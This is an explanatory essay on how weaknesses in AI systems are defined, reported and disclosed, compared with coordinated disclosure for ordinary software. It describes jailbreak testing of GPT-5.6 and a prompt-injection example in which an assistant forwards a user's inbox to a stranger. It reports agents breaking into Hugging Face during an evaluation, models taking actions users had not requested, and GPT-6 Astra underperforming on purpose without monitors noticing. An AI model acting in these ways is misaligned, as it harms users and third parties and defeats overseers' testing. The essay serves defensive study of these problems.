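# How substantial vulnerabilities in AI systems are defined, reported and disclosed

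## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and who checks for one?

Companies that build large AI models add safeguards meant to stop the models from giving harmful help. For instance, a developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a second program, called a classifier, that reads the conversation and blocks dangerous answers. Safeguards sometimes fail, and AI systems also have other weaknesses. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a weakness to whoever can fix it, and later to the public. Software companies have done this for about thirty years, but the rules for AI are still forming, and people in the field do not yet agree on which weaknesses are worth reporting.

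In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI got past the safeguards in every round and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests. A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model's safeguards fail, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. Some let the model carry out long tasks that involved finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its skill on public tests of offensive hacking.

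The few hours AISI needed and the model's undiminished skill suggest that the jailbreaks are serious. But AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of its policy and saw live how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Real attackers don't have that access, so they might need much longer. AISI told OpenAI, which worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks by launch. A hospital building a product on GPT-5.6 and a rival developer with similar safeguards would also have an interest in knowing. When OpenAI released the models, it had published a paragraph giving the domain, the approximate time taken and the effect, but not the technique. The paragraph also included AISI's expectation that more testing would find similar jailbreaks.

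### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

Four terms for such findings are in use, and they come from different professions. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare them in *FLARE-AI*, where they design a common reporting form for AI. Their broadest term, "flaw", covers any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. As a mild example, OpenAI prohibits gratuitous gore, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, followed the rules in about 71% of a set of deliberately hard test conversations, compared with 80% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This counts as a flaw even if no one attacks the model or is harmed.

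An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. In August 2026 the testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the previous month. OpenAI has since said, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. That may well be right, but the break-in still counts as an incident.

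Hazards and vulnerabilities fall between flaws and incidents. In their table, Longpre and colleagues define both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that safety engineers use the term "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability". Their reporting form distinguishes the two better because it includes a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. On that basis, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm, whether or not anyone has. The jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 clearly meet this definition.

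A hazard needs no such person. OpenAI tests whether its coding models can finish a job without overwriting changes that a user has made, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, a little below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Someone could lose a week's work that way with no attacker anywhere near. (If an attacker learned to trigger the overwriting on purpose, the same behaviour would be a vulnerability as well, so the two words don't divide the world cleanly.)

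Software security has an older and narrower definition. The standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, managed by the non-profit organisation MITRE. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the programme's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness whose exploitation damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks do not clearly meet this definition. An attacker who gets the model to write an exploit has stolen nothing from OpenAI, and the model keeps running. The damage falls on a third party, the owner of the software that the exploit breaks into. One could argue that the safeguards are part of the component and that their integrity has been lost, but a developer can reject that argument.

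DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did roughly that in 2025. CERT/CC, a centre in the United States that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, published a vulnerability note about jailbreaks. In its statement in the note, DeepSeek described the finding as a "traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was an "architectural-level vulnerability". The company also promised to keep improving its protections. In an earlier case, recounted by Cattell and colleagues, the security firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in a machine-learning malware detector made by Cylance. CERT/CC issued a note on it, but the finding never received a CVE entry.

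Even "flaw" has competing definitions. Cattell and colleagues define it as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design, which assumes that someone has defined them. Longpre and colleagues accept an unwritten policy as a basis, so they can count bias in a hiring model as a flaw even if its developer never wrote anything about fairness. That is harder to argue under Cattell and colleagues' definition, so they want developers to document intent and scope in much more detail than they do now.

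### Four kinds of weakness

It also matters where the fault sits, since that largely decides who can repair it and how.

Some weaknesses in AI systems are ordinary software bugs in the code around a model. Models run on libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and the CVE catalogue lists vulnerabilities in both. A programmer can find and correct the faulty lines, and customers can check whether they run the corrected version.

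Prompt injection is a vulnerability peculiar to AI systems, in which a system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and the assistant forwards the inbox to a stranger because one message told it to. The user did nothing wrong, and the surrounding code ran as written. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way of telling them apart. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model since September, claims that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the developer's account of its own product, and it does not rule out attacks that still work.

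Attackers can also combine the two kinds. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), roughly AISI's American counterpart, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on a user's behalf. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI chained conventional software flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that takes control of an agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the agent's session remotely and impersonated the user. CAISI's demonstration succeeded about half the time.

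A prompt injection usually harms the user, but in a safeguard failure such as a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and other people are at risk. How much a jailbreak achieves depends on how many layers of protection it gets past. In GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI combined refusal training with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer midway. Other programs scan the conversation, and OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that keeps trying to jailbreak the model. On a set of difficult examples, the scanning system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. A prompt that defeats the refusal training may therefore still yield nothing, so a report that says only "I jailbroke the model" leaves out most of what the developer needs to know.

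OpenAI also measured this for one attack. It spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and ran the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the full set of safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after further repairs, though that result applies only to this attack. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreak probably exists for any model, and AISI's tests support this view. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), every system the institute had tested was open to some form of bypass.

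If every model has such a weakness, the cost of finding one is a better measure of its seriousness than the fact that it exists. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This was within weeks of AISI's reports that it had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. I think the results differ because AISI tested before launch with privileged access, and OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported before FAR.AI's tests.

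In the remaining kind of vulnerability, the model behaves in ways that nobody asked for, without any attacker. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, and sometimes took or attempted actions they had not requested, though the absolute rates were low. This kind also includes deception. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing. The testers had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the result is much stronger evidence of what Astra can do than of what it does unprompted. It is still a problem for evaluators, because a model that can hide its abilities can make tests of those abilities unreliable.

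### Who checks, and how a weakness comes to light

AI assurance means checking an AI system or its developer against stated claims or standards, so that other people can rely on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits for the leading developers, divides this work into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, while evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation that runs it. Both are forms of assessment. An audit is a more systematic assessment, in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims. OpenAI's statement that it dealt with every finding from its private testers before launching GPT-5.6 is the sort of claim an auditor could verify, by obtaining the list of findings and retesting them.

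The developer builds the model and is usually the only party that can change it. An outside assessor, such as an auditing firm, a testing organisation or a government institute like AISI, checks it. Other researchers, at universities or working on their own, look for weaknesses without being invited. Companies that build products on the model (the code editor Cursor has offered Anthropic's Claude, for example) inherit weaknesses that they often cannot see or repair. Regulators need enough information to enforce whatever rules apply. The public bears much of the risk and generally knows the least. Once someone finds a weakness, these parties' interests soon conflict. A company building on the model wants early warning, while the developer may prefer that as few people as possible know before a repair is ready.

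Assessments that the developer has commissioned or agreed to can reveal weaknesses. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private testing organisations access for more than a month, starting on 3 June, and let them see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. Government institutes also work by agreement. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The main advantage of this route is that the assessor already has access and knows whom to contact. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's work, according to Burges Salmon. AISI's testing of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent uncovered more than a dozen further vulnerabilities that led to fixes.

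But the developer also has most of the power. Brundage and colleagues point out that access usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Invited assessors also may not be able to verify the fix. The Decoder reported that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided kept AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards worked.

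The other route is the unsolicited report, in which a researcher or user finds a weakness nobody asked them to look for and has to work out whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to tell where a report should go, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find jailbreaks still lack a safe and reliable way to tell the companies, even though the companies can usually fix them once they know.

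Some developers have begun inviting such reports through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid findings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre think the programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help keep safeguards effective, much as vulnerability disclosure has made ordinary software more secure.

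## How does software security handle reports of vulnerabilities?

Most researchers who find a weakness in ordinary software now practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, keeping the details private until there is a fix or an agreed time has passed. This private period is called an embargo.

In 2026, for example, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for weaknesses. One of those it found was in wolfSSL, a library that many devices use for encrypted connections. An attacker could have forged the certificate that proves a website's identity, and according to Anthropic the fake site would have looked perfectly legitimate to a visitor. Anthropic described the effect publicly after wolfSSL's developers had released a patch, and withheld its full technical analysis for some weeks more.

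### From private report to public advisory

Two international standards describe the vendor's part in this. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, where staff investigate the report and prepare a fix. The *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which CERT/CC published in 2017, covers the same ground for everyone involved, including the finder and the coordinator. (A coordinator is a neutral body that can step in when a vendor doesn't answer, or when many vendors share one weakness.)

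The process starts with a private report. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers bugs OpenAI finds in other people's software. It lists the usual contents of a report: a summary of the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce the fault. A security engineer reviews each report before it goes out. OpenAI prefers to send reports to the vendor's security address or through a private channel on GitHub, the code-hosting site, because anyone can read a public bug tracker.

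The vendor may then acknowledge the report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (March 2026 version) gives the vendor 30 days to respond before Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator. After acknowledging the report, the vendor's engineers try to reproduce the fault. Some reports end there because the fault isn't real. Others describe a real bug in code that no attacker could normally reach, and the maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project, often unpaid) may decide not to fix it.

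If the bug is real and matters, the vendor rates its severity, which largely determines how soon someone works on it. The finder and vendor may disagree about the rating, and Anthropic's policy is generally to accept the maintainer's. Engineers then write, test and release a patch. The vulnerability usually gets an identifier in the CVE catalogue, and the vendor publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions, the effect and the version that contains the fix. Users are still exposed until they install the fix, so finders often wait some weeks longer before publishing the technical details.

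### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

The wolfSSL weakness is listed as CVE-2026-5194, an identifier made up of a year and a serial number. MITRE started the CVE catalogue in 1999, when security products used different names for the same bug and administrators could not easily tell whether two warnings were about the same one. MITRE and several hundred other organisations, many of them software vendors, now assign the numbers.

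An identifier doesn't indicate how serious a vulnerability is, and the number of identifiers doesn't exactly match the number of bugs. Anthropic's published list of its findings includes two CVE numbers for a single flaw in open62541, a library for industrial equipment. Other maintainers have shipped fixes without publishing an advisory.

For seriousness, the industry mostly relies on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains it. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in the chat software Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login completely and gain administrator rights, with a score of 9.8. The list gives only the result, but the usual inputs for such a flaw reproduce it under version 3.1 of the system, which is still in wide use:

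| Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker strike from? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Does the attack depend on special conditions? | No | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account first? | No | 0.85 |
| Must another person do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | High | 0.56 |

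An eighth input, scope, records whether the damage spreads to components under a separate security authority. Here it does not, so the simpler version of the formula applies.

The first four weights, multiplied together and by a constant of 8.22, give the exploitability of the flaw:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The three losses combine so that each one adds less if the others are already high, and a second constant scales the result:

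6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The two parts sum to 9.76, and CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, so the base score is 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or higher are "critical". If the attacker had needed an ordinary user account, the third weight would have been 0.62 and the score 8.8, which is only "high".

The base score is the same for every installation. A chess club's Rocket.Chat server and a hospital's both get 9.8, though the consequences of a break-in are hardly comparable. The number of installations doesn't enter the calculation, and neither does the existence of a patch or of attackers already using the flaw. CVSS has further metrics for some of this, but someone has to fill them in, and the number people quote is usually the base score. Version 3.1 also has no input for physical injury, or for any loss other than confidentiality, integrity and availability. (Version 4.0,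 from 2023, added an optional safety metric and replaced the formula with a lookup table.)

A high severity score also doesn't mean that attackers will use a flaw. ITPro's *What's behind the explosion in zero-day exploits?* plotted the scores of 180 flaws that attackers had exploited since July 2014 and found that the average was falling. A company that patches only flaws rated "critical" would therefore miss many of the flaws attackers use.

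### How the 90-day deadline came about

In November 1988 a self-copying program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread across the early internet and disabled several thousand machines. The US Defense Department's research agency then funded CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University as a single place to report such problems. In its early years CERT/CC passed reports on to vendors and generally published nothing until a fix was ready. Critics complained that this gave vendors little reason to hurry, and that some left known vulnerabilities unfixed for years.

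Many of those critics gathered on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, where researchers posted full technical details, sometimes without warning the vendor first. Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers often knew about the holes already, so secrecy mainly kept administrators from protecting themselves. Vendors replied that publishing working attacks gave them to many more people, who could not have found the holes on their own. Both arguments have merit, and a deadline for disclosure is a compromise between them. It gives the vendor a limited time to work in private. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000.

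Project Zero, a Google team set up in 2014 to hunt for bugs in widely used software, including other companies', made the 90-day deadline the norm. It added a 14-day grace period in 2015 after talks with vendors (Willis, 2020), and in 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even when a vendor had patched the bug early. From 2021 it published 30 days after the patch instead, to give users time to install it. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team would publish the details on day 77 if the vendor patched on day 47, and on day 113 if it patched on day 83. If a vendor missed day 90 without a grace period, the team published at once. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would name the vendor and the product within about a week of each report, but would not describe the flaw.

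### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

The best-known study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), compared vulnerabilities that became public with those that stayed private, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the website that hosted Bugtraq. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and vendors in general patched severe flaws faster than mild ones. Vendors also patched faster when CERT/CC had handled the vulnerability, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts and sent useful analysis with its reports.

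However, nobody randomly assigned the vulnerabilities to public or private disclosure, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, replotted the same records, which cover 2001 to 2003, and disputed the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A simple plot and a statistical model could give different results here. If researchers tend to keep the worst flaws private and vendors patch those fastest, private reporting will seem to speed up patches more than it does. A model that accounts for severity can correct for part of this, but only for differences that someone recorded. The direction of the effect seems plausible to me, but I wouldn't put much weight on the 29 days, especially for software made twenty years later.

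Google (2015) reported that, of the first 154 Project Zero bugs to be fixed, vendors fixed 85% within 90 days. For the 73 bugs filed and fixed after 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. Some of that improvement arises because the later group covers less than five months, so it could not include bugs that took longer than that to fix.

This problem affects the later averages less. Vendors took about 80 days on average to fix a Project Zero bug in 2018, according to the team's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster*. Techzine's *‘Software vendors fix security bugs in 52 days on average’* gives 67 days for 2019, 54 for 2020 and 52 for 2021. Only one bug overran its deadline in 2021, although 14% needed the grace period. Schoen (2022) counted 376 reports from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 and declined to fix 14. The other 11 were still open, 8 of them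 past the deadline.

All of these bugs had a deadline, so there is no comparison group, and vendors may have sped up for other reasons, such as better tools for releasing updates. The figures do show that large vendors can usually meet a 90-day limit. They are much weaker evidence about small vendors, since Microsoft, Apple and Google itself received almost two thirds of the reports.

### Shorter deadlines and more reports

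In November 2026 both Project Zero and Anthropic decided that 90 days was too long. Under its new policy, Project Zero publishes a bug's details 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has a fix (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). The policy removes the grace period and the extra 30 days for installing the patch. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Exceptions remain for bugs that attackers are already exploiting, bugs whose details are already public, and vendors that want the details out sooner. Hardware bugs may also get more time in rare cases.

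Project Zero's reasons all concern large language models. Attackers can use the models to find and exploit bugs faster, and several people are now more likely to find the same bug during an embargo. Models also shorten the time it takes to turn a patch into a working attack, because the patch shows where the bug was. As a rough approximation, Project Zero now assumes that this takes no time. The team also finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

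These reasons support different parts of the policy. If attackers can work from the patch, waiting another month after its release protects few people, so there is a good argument for dropping the extra 30 days. The argument for publishing a bug that has no patch depends on how likely attackers are to find the bug anyway, and on whether a shorter deadline produces a faster fix. The vendors that Project Zero consulted had doubts about whether it would. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports their warnings that an immediate change could expose unfixed bugs and that some vendors might stop trying. They also feared having to fix Project Zero's bugs before more severe ones reported by others. The staged schedule is partly a response to these concerns.

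Anthropic's change takes effect sooner, for vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027. Vendors will have 30 days to fix those of high or critical severity and 45 days to fix the rest, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Anthropic will bring in a coordinator if a vendor hasn't replied after 15 days, instead of 30, and will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, instead of 45. It will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. The seven-day limit for bugs under active attack stays the same. Anthropic says the old limits were based on the assumptions that fixes happen at human speed and that someone else is unlikely to find the same bug, and that neither still holds.

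Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether disclosure deadlines should depend on a bug's severity. Project Zero ignores severity because, it argues, severe bugs are no easier for attackers to find than mild ones. Even if that is true, expected harm also depends on the damage a bug could do, and a maintainer who can fix only a few bugs quickly should choose the worst. The disagreement matters less than it seems, since Project Zero tries to report only serious bugs. A practical weakness of Anthropic's approach is that a maintainer could gain 15 days by rating a high-severity bug as medium, if Anthropic continues to accept maintainers' ratings.

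Fixed deadlines are also not universal. OpenAI's policy has none. The company usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it if the vendor is unresponsive or attackers are already using the flaw.

Google has also changed what it publishes about its own products. From 1 December 2026, it will automatically publish reports that earned $10,000 or more in its main bug bounty, at least 30 days after the fix. Google's *Expanding Transparency* explains that past reports help researchers and their AI agents do better work. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because agents now write reports as well as find bugs. Publishing reports after the fix can't reduce duplicates much, since most presumably arrive before the bug is fixed.

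Volunteers often have to read the vulnerability reports sent to open-source projects. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered so far in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. The real number must be higher, because CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners in a single programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, suggested that Project Zero's new policy would put more pressure on already stressed defenders, and warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

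Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero disagrees, saying that volunteer projects fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except for one that took 31. This is the most direct evidence on the question. But Project Zero's reports are carefully checked and easy to reproduce, and maintainers may have prioritized them, so this record doesn't show that they fixed other bugs as quickly.

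Anthropic's figures look much worse. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 findings to open-source maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about one in eight of those reported. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 without an independent check, so those may include false alarms. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the Anthropic findings they checked. Even so, some serious bugs had passed the existing 90-day limit without a fix, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days. Those projects will find a 30-day limit harder to meet, even though Anthropic tries to send a patch or workaround with each report.

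Maintainers could use AI to sort reports and draft patches, as Anthropic suggests. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a security mailing list, Walton (2026) likes the idea but points out that it requires a very thorough set of tests, because people will check less of the work themselves. Using a public AI service on an embargoed bug also gives the details to the company that runs it.

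Some maintainers have begun to doubt that embargoes are worthwhile. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, started the thread in April by asking whether to treat any bug found with a language model as easy for others to find. He later explained that handling so many reports in private was causing more accidental leaks, and that making them public at once would let more people help with the fixes. Colleagues replied that searching with these models is still slow and expensive, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, longer than the 90-day maximum embargo for Stanley's projects. Coopersmith (2026) added in May that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers seemed to share Stanley's doubts. Stanley decided to keep embargoes for the cases that need them and to ask colleagues to be careful about what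 they type into a public model.

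## Why do AI weaknesses fit that process badly?

Weaknesses in AI models often lack several properties that most software bugs share and that software disclosure relies on. An engineer can reproduce a software bug by following the steps in a report, and a patch removes it. One vendor or project is responsible for the code, people generally agree that the behaviour is wrong, and the corrected version replaces the old one as users install it.

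People in software security noticed the mismatch early. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, examined what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that such flaws are often harder to pin down than software bugs, because a model's logic is shaped by data rather than written by a programmer. These flaws can still be easy to exploit.

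### AI products in the CVE catalogue

Some AI weaknesses do fit the process. Cattell and colleagues cite CVE-2023-29374 in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models. Through prompt injection, an attacker could run code on the computer that hosted the application, threatening confidentiality, integrity and availability. The maintainers could fix this by stopping the library from running whatever the model wrote, without making the model itself more resistant to prompt injection. LangChain users could then check their version number to see whether they had the fix. In February 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a note on a similar weakness in PandasAI, a tool for querying data tables in plain language.

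CVE-2019-20634 fits the process less well. According to Cattell and colleagues, it was the first identifier for a problem that a machine-learning model itself caused. The model belonged to the email security company Proofpoint. An attacker with a great many examples and the scores the model gave them could build a copy of it to practise on. The remedy was to limit the information the service returned, so even here engineers changed the software around the model. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted only these two machine-learning entries, apart from ordinary bugs in libraries such as PyTorch.

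So a prompt injection is a good candidate for an identifier if it makes a particular piece of software run code or leak data, but a jailbreak that produces only dangerous text is not. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (2026) describes a separate programme for problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities but could still lead to abuse. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes.

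### Faults that appear only some of the time

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt later. Attackers can exploit this by trying many times. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a demonstration in which a chatbot at first refused to help AISI's testers make anthrax, then gave them a step-by-step recipe after thousands of automated attempts.

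Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives totals for 22 models: 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards, and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about 3.4%. The total mixes good and bad attacks on strong and weak models, so it isn't the success rate of any particular attack, but suppose that one did work 3.4% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

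1 − (1 − 0.034)ⁿ

which comes to 50% for 20 attempts and 97% for 100. An engineer who tries the reported prompt 20 times therefore has an even chance of seeing nothing and closing the report as a false alarm. An attacker with a script would hardly notice the difficulty. A report on this kind of fault needs to give the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

The model may also have changed since the researcher tested it. Cattell and colleagues point out that most commercial models run on the developer's servers, where users can't easily tell which version they are getting, and that outsiders can't reproduce a problem once the developer has dealt with it. If a second researcher tries the attack and fails, the developer may have fixed the fault or changed the model for an unrelated reason, or the attack may have failed by chance.

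One success isn't always worth reporting, either. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use. According to Cattell and colleagues, even thousands of missed emails may only call for new training data, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth knowing about. A developer can't accept some other failures even once. Giving working instructions for a nerve agent would presumably be one. Cattell and colleagues see no general rule for the cases in between, so someone has to judge each one.

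### What a fix consists of

In December 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned security staff not to treat prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field such as a login form and the database runs it. Programmers can often block SQL injection by strictly separating commands from users' text, as SecurityBrief UK explains. Language models don't reliably make that separation. According to the ADS Group's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), the NCSC thinks prompt injection may therefore never be totally mitigated.

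Jailbreaks present much the same problem. A developer that learns of one has three main options:

- It can retrain the model on examples of the attack so that the model refuses them. Retraining changes the weights, the numbers that determine all of the model's answers, so the developer has to check that the model hasn't got worse at other things or begun to refuse harmless requests.
- It can train a new classifier to recognise the attack, or make an existing one stricter. This is usually quicker because the main model stays as it is. But a stricter classifier also stops more legitimate users, such as a student with a question about toxins.
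- It can ban the accounts that used the jailbreak, which works until their owners open new ones.

None of these deletes a faulty line of code, because there isn't one. The model and the classifier both learn from examples, so a variant that differs enough from those examples may still get through. This is consistent with AISI's expectation that more testing of GPT-5.6 would find similar jailbreaks.

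Lowering an attack's success rate can still help a lot. Suppose a fix reduces the rate from 10% per attempt to 1%, and the developer bans any account after 20 suspicious requests. By the same formula, an attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban falls from 88% to 18%. Without the ban, the fix only slows the attacker, who needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success instead of 7. AISI's experience is consistent with this kind of gradual improvement. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

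This makes it hard to write the equivalent of a software advisory, which names the version that contains the fix. For a jailbreak, an accurate advisory would have to include success rates before and after the repair and the developer's method of measuring them. It is also unclear what would count as meeting a 90-day deadline.

Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this statement, dispute that fixes must take so long. They say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

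They may be talking about different tasks. Blocking a reported jailbreak can be quick, and OpenAI worked on the ones AISI found in GPT-5.6 in the weeks before launch. Training a model to resist jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet is a long-term effort, and no developer has managed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the stronger argument about reporting, because a developer can't block a jailbreak it hasn't heard of. Even if Google is right about the time needed, that is a reason for a longer embargo rather than for having no programme. But a classifier that generalises from "a few examples" to a whole class of attacks may also block many harmless requests, and the developer needs time to find out whether it does.

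### No shared patch and no recall

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the note that DeepSeek disputed, describes two techniques that each worked on several companies' products. Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* lists eight affected services: the five in its title, plus Claude, Meta AI and Mistral AI.

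Many software products can also share a bug, and coordinators such as CERT/CC have long experience of alerting all the vendors. The bug is usually in code that the products share, so the project that maintains the code writes one patch, and each vendor can search its own products to see whether it needs the patch. Most of the eight AI services run on models that different companies trained separately, so each company has to make and test its own fix, and they will finish at different times. If the first to finish publishes the details, attackers can try the technique on the other services. No one can search a model for the fault, so the only way to find out whether a ninth service is affected is to try the attack on it.

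Replacing the old version is in one respect easier for AI than for ordinary software. When a developer changes a model on its own servers, every user gets the change at once, including those who never install updates. But Cattell and colleagues warn that a problem fixed in one version of a model can return in the next. They want developers to keep the data from each accepted report and repeat the test periodically.

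Open-weight models are much harder to repair, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the copies that people already have. Old versions of ordinary software also survive for years, but the people running them are usually the ones at risk, so they have a reason to update. With a jailbreak, the person holding the old copy may be the attacker, who benefits from keeping it. No company can monitor that person's conversations or cut off their access.

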